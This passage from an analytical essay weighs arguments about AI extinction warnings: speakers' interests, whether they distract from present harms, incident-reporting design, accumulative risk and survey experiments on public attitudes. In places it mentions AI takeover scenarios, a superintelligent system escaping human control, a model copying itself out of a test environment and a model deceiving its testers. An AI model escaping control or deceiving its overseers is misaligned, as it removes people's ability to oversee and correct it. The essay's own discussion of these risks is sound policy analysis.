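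These companies may have had their own reasons to play down the danger. Lovely cites a book by Cade Metz that describes a 2014 meeting where Mark Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. For a company in that position, 0.6 is probably far too high an estimate of the chance of a groundless warning.

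OpenAI and Anthropic are different because people worried about AI founded them. Altman wrote in February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI's formal launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on AI didn't mention extinction. In October 2024 Amodei published a long essay about how well things could go with AI.

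Lovely thinks their tone changed because their companies had grown and now had investors, lawyers and regulators to think about. A reader replied that Altman's record also fits someone who talked up the danger while it attracted money and dropped the subject once safety became expensive. Lovely largely agreed that this may have happened in at least one case, but guessed that Altman had meant what he wrote in 2015. Both explanations predict the change in tone, so it is poor evidence about Altman's sincerity.

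### People who left, and people with no stake

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was prepared to give up millions of dollars in company shares to speak out. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous*, argues that the sales theory can't explain his case. Hinton's departure from Google and Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic are similar.

A person who sacrifices a lot to give a warning is probably sincere. Speaking out can also bring podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that lobby against AI, as Alex Kantrowitz wrote in his newsletter Big Technology in September 2026. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* is harsher about advocates who have made alarm their career and main source of income. But few of these advocates could expect to earn as much as Kokotajlo was willing to lose.

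Sincere people can still be mistaken. Prasad, in *Is there a ‘10%’ chance AI kills us all*, doesn't doubt that people who warn of extinction believe it, but he recalls sincere medical predictions that failed, such as Francis Collins's promise that by 2015 doctors would use genomics to choose a patient's blood pressure pill. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts Coxon's account of what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think, but sees less reason to trust their judgment outside their technical field, for example about how a war between people and machines would go. Technical knowledge does help in judging whether a system might escape control, so Marcus's objection applies mainly to the later steps of the argument.

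Academics without company stakes come closest to the disinterested expert in the example. Lovely names Bengio, who stayed out of the large technology companies. Prospect reported that Hinton, who is no longer at Google, told the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026 that a risk above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". But Bender is also an academic, and she dismisses such talk as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab. In the example, if one disinterested expert warned and another, who had the same habits and judged independently, did not, the probability would be about 23% instead of 40%.

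### Sceptics with interests of their own

In The Batch's *The psychology of AI doom*, Ng repeated his charge that large companies spread fear to burden their competitors. He himself runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, and strict rules could hurt them. LeCun, then at Meta, and the investor Andreessen also had something to lose from such rules.

Denials by investors in AI should be discounted in the same way as the companies' warnings. Suppose an investor would deny the danger with probability 0.9 if the risk is not serious and 0.6 if it is. The denial would then lower a listener's estimate of the probability that the risk is serious from 10% to about 7%. It would therefore also be wrong to conclude that AI is dangerous because an investor in AI calls it safe.

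People are rarely consistent about discounting a claim because of the speaker's interests. Aikin warns that people find personal criticism relevant when it hurts an opponent and irrelevant when it hurts someone they like. A reader who ignores Altman because of OpenAI's commercial interests should check whether she also ignores Andreessen because of his investments, and vice versa.

### Do many experts count as many witnesses?

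The 2023 extinction statement had hundreds of signatures. In the example, warnings from two disinterested experts who reached their views independently would raise the probability from 10% to 80%, and a few more would make it close to certain. Critics object that many of the people who warn share funders, friends and ideas.

LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble, not the apocalypse* traces the industry's preoccupation with AI to a small online world. There, the billionaire Peter Thiel funded the research institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn of extinction. Jacobin points to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. People in the movement have long exchanged estimates of the probability of doom.

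In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and argues that a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's opinion. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this example doesn't hold in general. An argument from Jennifer Lackey, discussed in Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, gives one reason to agree with Coady. A follower who checks the guru's reasoning, or even just his reliability, before agreeing has contributed some evidence of her own.

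Barnett proposes asking how predictable the agreement was. He imagines one person who judges a chicken's sex by its head movements and millions who judge it by its strut, with both methods right 90% of the time. If the millions say male and the one says female, an onlooker who trusts everyone to apply their method correctly should consider the two equally likely, because the millions all used the same method.

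By this standard, shared arguments may matter more than shared money. Two researchers with different funders are partly repeating one opinion if they both rely on the reasoning in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A shared funder might have picked people who already agreed, although its money would then make their side look larger than it was.

A warning that is partly dependent on an earlier one is still evidence, but weaker evidence than an independent warning. Suppose that after one expert has warned, a colleague would also warn with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.6 if it is not. The colleague's warning would raise the probability that the risk is serious from 40% to 50%, whereas an independent warning would raise it to 80%.

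Bengio's warning is harder to dismiss in this way than one from someone who joined a safety institute because they feared AI. He became prominent on the subject only in 2023, after a long career in the field. LeCun has a similar professional background and rejects the warning, so that background doesn't determine a person's opinion. Sceptics can also take their views from each other, and many now repeat the same explanation of why companies talk about doom.

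### Talk of doom as advertising

The explanation is that warnings about AI's danger help sell it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to sell enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. Customers may well infer that such a machine can also handle ordinary tasks like email. Prasad makes the same point about medical advice and computer code. Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

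Investors also hear these warnings, and Marcus contends that venture capitalists put in billions more whenever someone shouts that AI will kill everyone, and that a decade of such talk has made the frontier companies richer. Investment and alarm have grown together, but both would also have grown if the models had become more capable, so the link doesn't show that the warnings brought in the money.

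Kantrowitz replied in Big Technology that the warnings do the opposite of good marketing. AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians had used the latest warnings from Anthropic researchers to call for hearings and pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. He thought the episode could hurt both offerings, and said that if anyone had meant the warnings as marketing, they were a massive failure.

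The LessWrong post adds that if doom sold products, every AI company would use it, but Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek do not. It also counts Musk's company xAI among those that do not, which is odd because Musk himself has long issued warnings. A better point is that Amodei's optimistic essay appeared while Anthropic was raising a lot of money, just when a frightening one should have been most useful if doom sold products.

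Kantrowitz's reply works best for employees who speak out on their own, since they can alarm voters without having planned a campaign for anyone. It is weaker for a system card or an executive's speech, which a company can aim at customers. The same warning might also please an investor and frighten a senator, so it could help or hurt the company overall. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that when companies tell Americans that future AI could be vastly more powerful, people ask why the companies are racing to build it.

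A political backlash would make a warning better evidence only if it discouraged groundless warnings more than well-founded ones. Suppose it cut the chance that a company would warn of a danger that wasn't real from 0.6 to 0.3, and left the chance that it would warn of a real one at 0.9. A reader who thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real would then raise that to 25% after a warning, compared with about 14% without the backlash. If the backlash halved both of the company's chances of warning, the reader's estimate would still rise only to about 14%.

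Serazio says that talk of doom helps sell AI whether or not anyone intends it to, and that the risk may still be real. This version of the advertising claim is plausible, but it does not count against the warning.

### Believing the warning and backing the rule

When a company says that AI is dangerous and asks for a licensing law, it makes one claim about the danger and another about the remedy. Aikin suggests double-checking the case for a policy when the person making it would gain from its adoption, whether or not it worked, and would not suffer if it failed. This advice applies especially to the company's claim about the remedy.

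If a company were just as likely to support a licence that only kept out competitors as one that made AI safer, lawmakers could not infer from its support whether the licence would make AI safer, even if they had good reason to believe the company's warning. They would have to examine the licence itself, including what the tests measure and who can afford to take them.

Someone can therefore take the danger very seriously and still accept Howard's case against licensing. People who think extinction is far-fetched might support outside audits, because a competent auditor could also find discrimination or security flaws.

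## Must a society choose between present harms and future catastrophe?

An auditor who can look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities has limited time, so somebody has to tell her which to look for first. Critics who call extinction warnings a distraction think the warnings have led to the wrong job being prioritized. Defenders of the warnings usually reply that she can do both. Who is right depends on how much the two jobs overlap and how much time she has.

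### The distraction claim, step by step

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the distraction claim from newspapers and blogs and rebuilt them as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- more hype about AI and more investment in it
- technology executives who dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation
- companies that frame public debate around future risks
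- politicians who write laws for AI systems that don't exist yet

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Because the conclusion suits his employer, readers have reason to check the evidence.

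Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues find no sign that talk of extinction caused the increase. They suggest that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made more people worry, which is plausible, but they don't test it. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* also alleged that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations. The funding figure can't settle that claim, because it wouldn't include what a government spends on military AI for fear of a rival. In response to the worry that the money distracts from present harms, Swoboda and colleagues point out that some of it could pay for work on them, though nothing obliges investors to spend it that way.

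They accept that executives are prominent in policy discussions, but note that academics, politicians and charities also signed the 2023 extinction statement. This is thin evidence, because a list of signatures shows little about who gets to see a minister or comment on a draft law. Their argument about causes is better. Tobacco and energy executives had great influence over policy while playing down the dangers of their products, so AI executives probably owe their influence to money and position more than to warnings of catastrophe. An executive who argues for self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms, but executives in many industries do that.

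Swoboda and colleagues rely on two news stories from 2024 in their discussion of corporate framing. In the first, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so Google evidently cared about a present harm. In the second, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from taking safety concerns to regulators. Neither story is much evidence of what companies say to lawmakers, since a company could easily talk about the distant future in public while keeping its staff quiet about present problems.

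*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) provides newer and broader evidence from a search of the technical documents for seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025. Companies discussed discrimination and hate speech throughout the period, and gave more attention to cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in the last two years. They hardly mentioned addiction to chatbots or the loss of skills among people who rely on them. Academic research had the same gap, with only 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealing with such threats to the mind.

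In these documents, attention to catastrophic misuse did not displace attention to discrimination. But the search counted any mention as attention, so it can't show how much effort went into each problem, and it did not cover loss of control to AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect of addiction, including weak legal pressure, the difficulty of measuring addiction and the companies' commercial interests. A company that earns money from engaged users has a reason to overlook addiction whether or not anyone is discussing extinction.

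The evidence on legislation has held up least well. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite California Governor Gavin Newsom's decisions in 2024 to sign bills on deepfakes and veto one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and later that year Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risk. The veto was weak evidence even in 2024, because the legislature had already spent time debating, amending and passing the bill.

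The reconstruction also has a gap. All four effects work through companies or politicians, but the simplest way for one subject to distract from another is to use up the time, money and people the other needed. Swoboda and colleagues address this only when they discuss the second premise. They reply that attention isn't always zero-sum and that a large risk can lead people to look at smaller ones too, but they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudice from their training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that useless.

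### The argument from human frailty

Some critics go further and say there is little need to study an AI takeover at all. They argue that AI could cause a catastrophe only in combination with ordinary human failings such as carelessness, greed and poor regulation. Society already has good reasons to correct those failings, they say, and doing so would also take care of existential risk.

An essay in Noema comes close to this position. It accepts that AI could kill millions, perhaps through software connected to nuclear weapons, but argues that a flawed and fairly stupid system is more likely to cause such a disaster than a superintelligent one. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* needed only a simple set of rules on a tape. The essay suggests that work on present concerns would also help against longer-term dangers.

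Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting familiar failings would remove many serious risks. But anyone correcting those failings has to know which ones matter most, and that may require studying the takeover scenarios. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. If a defender of the argument calls this a collective failing, then every technological accident comes down to human frailty, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do. People also might not get a second chance to correct their mistakes if a superintelligent system escaped their control.

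### What the two goals compete for

The *Nature* editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists had come to dominate the discussion of risk and regulation. In a 2024 blog post summarised by Swoboda and colleagues, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argued that companies use existential risk to present themselves as responsible, which takes the pressure off them to deal with the harm they already cause. He argued that politicians use it to distract from their own failure to deal with that harm.

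The strongest argument that work on present harms competes with work on future catastrophe is that both draw on scarce time and staff. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings in a session. A regulator might have ten people who know how to test a large model, and if six of them spend the year finding out whether models can help design a pathogen, only four are left to examine hiring software, credit scoring and chatbots for children. Chalkidis and Søgaard compare the choice to triage, the sorting of patients by urgency when a hospital can't treat everyone at once.

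Money and working time are scarce too. In *Evidence uncertainty and existential risk*, a podcast interview with Thorstad, the hosts say that views about humanity's long-term future now affect billions of dollars and thousands of careers. It is hard to tell how much of this money and work would otherwise have gone toward AI's present harms. A donor who funds research on superintelligence might otherwise have funded research on biased algorithms, or bought malaria nets. An engineer who joins a safety institute might otherwise have gone into finance.

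Some measures serve only one of the two goals. Guarding a model's parameters against theft makes it harder for terrorists to use the model, but it doesn't help a tenant whom screening software has wrongly rejected. A law that applies only above a high threshold of computing power will probably miss the screening software, because such programs can be small.

A safety measure may even make present harms worse. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, warns that official talk of safety could let harmful products pass as "safe AI" because they work as their makers intended. His examples are racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing and software that sets poverty wages for gig workers. His evidence that this has already affected regulation is weak. He compares the European Union's 2021 draft AI law, where "safety" meant the safety of people, with a December 2023 press release, where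 it meant a property of the AI. But the sentence he quotes from the press release also includes a commitment to respect fundamental rights.

Urgency is another ground for putting present harms first. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published within a day or so of the extinction statement it answered, argued that priorities should be urgent as well as important. It said that if the executives who signed the statement really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should close their data centres and hand everything over to governments. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is milder, saying that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but that superintelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need governing.

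A distant danger can still be urgent if the precautions take a long time. A city that expects a flood in thirty years may have to start building a barrier now. The essay's challenge is strongest against a signatory who thinks the danger is close and unstoppable, but much weaker against one who thinks it is ten years away and that an inspection system would take ten years to build.

### What they share

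Price and Connelly (2023), who have both directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, answered the editorial a few weeks later in *Nature and the Machines*. They found it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Their argument is incomplete, because a regulator that worries about both present and future harms may still have only ten testers to divide between them.

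Their better reply is that the dangers are connected. If algorithms that keep people hooked on their phones are adding to a mental health crisis, society will find it harder to cope with every other threat. Some near-term dangers, such as the possible use of chatbots to help develop weapons, come to light only because someone is watching the newest models. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME, Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise argued that the danger of doomsday was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

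Present harms and future catastrophes also share many causes. A company hurrying to beat a rival may cut short its tests for both bias and help with weapons. If nobody outside the company can inspect the model, outsiders can't discover either fault. And if the company pays nothing for the damage it does, it has little financial reason to prevent any harm, small or large, unless that harm might also destroy the company.

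Tools that address these causes should therefore help with both problems. The usual candidates are outside testing, liability for harm, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. For example, the agreements OpenAI allegedly made its staff sign would have silenced an employee who found racial bias just as effectively as one who found signs that a model was deceiving its testers.

Worry about a future AI catastrophe may increase concern about present harms, contrary to the distraction claim, because a voter who hears that developers can't reliably control their models has a new reason to doubt a vendor's assurance that its hiring software is fair. In survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce people's concern about present harms. In data that Erich Grunewald gathered in 2023, interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk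 of extinction increased. The two camps have also sometimes backed the same bills.

Even if worries about present and future harms reinforce each other, that doesn't by itself give a regulator more testers. If alarm about extinction persuades a parliament to double the regulator's staff, both goals gain, even if most of the new people work on catastrophic risk. If the staff stays at ten, the goals compete for their time, however sympathetic the voters are. The complements argument is therefore strongest while politicians are still deciding whether to regulate and how much to spend, and the critics have the better case once the budget is fixed.

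### The example of incident reporting

Both camps would want much the same things from a law requiring companies to tell a public authority when an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Reporting has to be compulsory because companies would rather keep quiet. Employees who report a problem need protection from dismissal, and the authority needs staff who can recognise when a fault at one company has also appeared at another.

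The camps would start to disagree over what counts as an incident. If a model copies itself out of a test environment, engineers can record what happened and when, but biased hiring software produces no such event. Deepak P. describes an applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons linked to her race or gender. She has to prove that it wronged her, but the system doesn't explain its decisions, so she may never learn that she has anything to report. He distinguishes openness about a system's code and data, about the objectives its makers gave it, and about the reasons for each decision. She mainly needs the reasons. A reporting law without a duty to explain decisions could work perfectly for escaped models and still miss cases like hers.

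They would also disagree about who should read the reports. Deepak P. objects that Biden's order required developers to share safety test results with the government but not with the public. The objection is sound for a hiring tool, since applicants and their lawyers could use the results. But a detailed public report of how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help someone else make one.

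| Design choice | To give early warning of catastrophe | To deal with present harms |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Single events, including near misses | Patterns across many ordinary decisions |
| Who must report | Developers of the most capable models | Anyone who uses AI to make decisions about people |
| Who may read the report | The government, if details could help an attacker | The public and the people affected |
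| What happens next | The developer delays or withdraws the model | The company corrects the decision and pays compensation |

One law could cover both present harms and future catastrophes, with some reports public and others secret. It would need a bigger agency than a law on catastrophes alone, because thousands of employers, landlords and insurers use AI to make decisions about people, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A government short of money would be tempted to oversee only those few companies, so critics who fear that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms have good reason to watch for this.

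### Near-term and long-term

Part of the quarrel may come from the words that people use for it. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the usual division of AI worries into "near-term" and "long-term" mixes up four separate questions. (Carina Prunkl later worked on the reconstruction of the distraction claim with Swoboda.) The questions concern:

- *capabilities*: whether to study today's AI or far more advanced systems
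- *impacts*: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further ahead
- *certainty*: whether to prefer problems that people understand well or more speculative ones
- *extremity*: whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest

Each of these questions is a matter of degree, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. Someone might study how today's algorithms could entrench inequality for generations, or how the amount of data AI uses is changing what people expect of privacy. That work concerns current capabilities and distant impacts, so it belongs to neither camp as people normally describe them. Prunkl and Whittlestone say that most of their own research is of this kind, and that others have neglected such work because of the two-way split.

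The split also leads people to answer arguments that nobody made. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied to Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. The real disagreement was whether anyone could do useful work on the problem so far ahead. Ng took the sceptical side in 2015, when no AI system could hold a decent conversation, by comparing worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison gets weaker with each generation of models.

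The most extreme harms are usually also the least certain, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension may be the main thing dividing the two groups. They don't claim that better labels would end the dispute. The tension reflects moral disagreements about, for instance, whether people alive now have a stronger claim than people not yet born, or whether the worst-off should come first. Someone who believes the worst-off come first will probably work on AI and social justice regardless of the forecasts.

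### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

People who disagree about morality can still vote for the same bill. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow a term from constitutional law, the *incompletely theorized agreement*, for agreeing on a practical measure without resolving the deeper disagreement. They recommend such agreements when the disagreement seems unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Their best-known precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in which governments with very different philosophies accepted one list of rights.

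Stix and Maas suggest several areas where the AI camps could do the same. Both have reasons to restrict military AI and fight disinformation. Both might want researchers to think about misuse before they publish, one side out of concern about criminals and vulnerable groups, the other out of concern about what advanced systems could do later. Rules against covertly shaping people's opinions would please critics of commercial surveillance and philosophers who fear that one generation could use technology to make its values permanent. Stix and Maas add that everyone should want to know when institutions that govern AI become vulnerable to regulatory capture.

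Stix and Maas base their case for cooperation on history. In the early 2000s nanotechnology researchers feuded publicly over what the technology could do, and may have lost a chance to influence policy as a result. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on standards for recombinant DNA, and a community of natural and social scientists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Three cases can't show that unity caused the successes, and Stix and Maas say only that the feud may have done damage. The scientists who worked towards the missile treaty also shared a goal, which the AI camps do not.

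Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement on policy that sets aside the reasons for it has drawbacks. It may collapse when circumstances change, and nobody will know in advance where it will fail. It can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It can also amount to no more than a phrase like "responsible AI", which anyone can sign because it requires nothing. They advise tying any agreement to a specific measure, such as a certificate that a product earns by passing named tests. Even then, as the incident-reporting table suggests, people who support a rule for different reasons will want different details.

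### Catastrophe by accumulation

A bolder way to reconcile the camps is to argue that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses *decisive* risk to mean the familiar scenario in which a single event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Under *accumulative* risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

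She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Propaganda tailored to each reader has made public debate almost impossible. Household devices are full of security holes, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilisation by itself. Then a cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. The markets, which AI had already made unstable, crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and they drift into war.

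The mechanism is easy to believe up to a point. Engineers have long studied how one failed power station can overload the next, and a society that trusts its institutions probably does handle a blackout better. It is harder to believe the last step, from a collapse to one that humanity never recovers from. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so trouble in one region quickly spreads everywhere, as it did with COVID-19. That explains how a collapse could spread but not why nobody could ever recover from it, and the world did recover from the pandemic. The scenario also needs a simultaneous attack on three continents to set off the collapse, and an attack on that scale would be a disaster even in a healthy society.

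Kasirzadeh's argument is more persuasive in the weaker version she also offers, where the outcome is catastrophic but not existential. It gives the safety camp a reason to care about disinformation and surveillance that doesn't depend on sympathy for the other side. It gives them less reason to care about the unfairly rejected job applicant. Kasirzadeh herself says that not every social risk could grow into an existential one, and an unfair rejection is wrong even if it reduces only one person's income.

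She expects the two kinds of risk to need different institutions. She wants central control to prevent a decisive catastrophe, with international monitoring of advanced AI modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulating harms, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine the two in tiers. Some people who fear concentrated power would object to the central tier, even if they liked the network.

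### Do the stakes settle it?

Many people in the safety camp would say that this treats the two concerns too equally. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his worries were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". *Longtermists*, who hold that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, have turned this view into an argument about numbers.

Crary (2026), a critic of the view that preventing future catastrophes should come first, traces it to Bostrom in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*. Bostrom argued in 2003 that spreading through space would be so valuable that reducing the risks to it should be humanity's top moral priority. *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”* mentions one estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² people. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by one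 in a trillion would save 10⁴⁰ lives on average, and no work on biased software could do as much good.

Thorstad replies that such calculations leave out later risks. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century. It would then survive nine more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk, but not later ones, would raise that average to ten. If the risk were 1% per century, the average would rise from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, which is large but far less than 10⁵² lives. Even with a risk of only 0.001% per thousand years, humanity would have about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years.

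The estimated benefit of reducing risk is enormous again if the danger is temporary. If humanity faced a 10% risk this century and only 0.001% per thousand years after that, survivors could expect to last about 100 million years, and eliminating this century's risk would add about 10 million years to humanity's expected survival. So the longtermist has to believe that the danger is high now and will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. Some think that wiser institutions or settlements in space would bring this about, but Thorstad finds the arguments for it weak.

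However, people can take extinction seriously without caring about the distant future. Price and Connelly base their argument on the eight billion people alive now and on the ordinary safety rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. Hospitals test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a heart attack would be so much worse. Price and Connelly suggest the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. A 1% chance of extinction would be 100,000 times higher and amount to 80 million deaths on average.

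This is a good argument for spending much more on preventing catastrophe than a government would spend on an ordinary remote danger. But the size of the danger isn't enough to decide how to spend the next million dollars, because the money might barely reduce it. If a million dollars cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight living people on average. The same sum might pay for an audit that restored benefits to thousands of families. The two are hard to compare, and no one can measure a change of one in a billion.

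Some duties don't depend on how present harms compare with future catastrophe. If a public agency's software wrongly cuts off a disabled man's benefits, the agency has to restore them, even if its staff are busy working to reduce the risk of extinction.

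## Survey experiments on whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries

If extinction warnings distract the public from the harm AI does now, people who have just read such warnings should take that harm less seriously than people who haven't. Researchers can test this by choosing at random who reads the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran this test with 10,800 people and found no consistent sign of distraction. But they mostly measured what people believe about AI, and critics also worry about what people pay attention to and what governments do.

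### The headline experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to choose hypotheses to fit the results. Through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, they recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

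Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

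Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it, which Hoes and Gilardi call *capability*. The researchers later realised that an answer might reflect both the probability of a problem and its seriousness, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

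The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
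| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

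The extinction headlines made AI seem modestly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also increases, but only the February one is clearly more than chance.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so chance could produce a few results like this, and after correction the P value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The drop didn't recur in June. The June estimate and its uncorrected P value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any drop among those Americans was probably small. However, half of the May participants were British, and the June experiment didn't include anyone from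 Britain.

In June, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because human extinction would be worse than biased software. Perhaps many people scored both near the top of the scale, or didn't take the statements about extinction literally. In either case, the impact ratings are a poor guide to which harms people would prioritize.

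The article's title is firmer than these results justify. In a University of Zurich statement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. By contrast, a LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, treated the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post does make the fair point that Hoes was unlikely to be biased in favor of people who warn of extinction, since she had described that scenario on social media as "sci-fi doom".

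### What the ratings leave out

A person can still believe that hiring software discriminates but no longer read about it, donate to fight it, or ask political candidates what they would do about it. Ratings of likelihood and impact would not show that change.

The choice of control group also matters. The participants in it saw no headlines, but in a newspaper a story about extinction usually takes the place of another story. To measure the effect of replacing one story with another, researchers should compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms. A control group that reads about some other aspect of AI would also help separate the effect of extinction warnings from the effect of thinking about AI at all. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a group like this in a survey of AI experts. Some experts read a warning, such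 as one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and others read a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI that didn't mention existential risk. But the aim was to compare arguments for AI safety, not to test whether the experts lost interest in present harms.

Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than years of news coverage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a longer session at Harvard. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk, then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and from the audience after that. Surveys before and after the event asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the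 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

People with little previous knowledge raised their estimates most, by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The event had no control group, the speaker helped run the survey, and 93% of those 89 people had agreed before it began that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares's results show that an hour of argument can raise fear of extinction among interested people, but they didn't ask about present harms, so we can't tell how it affects other worries.

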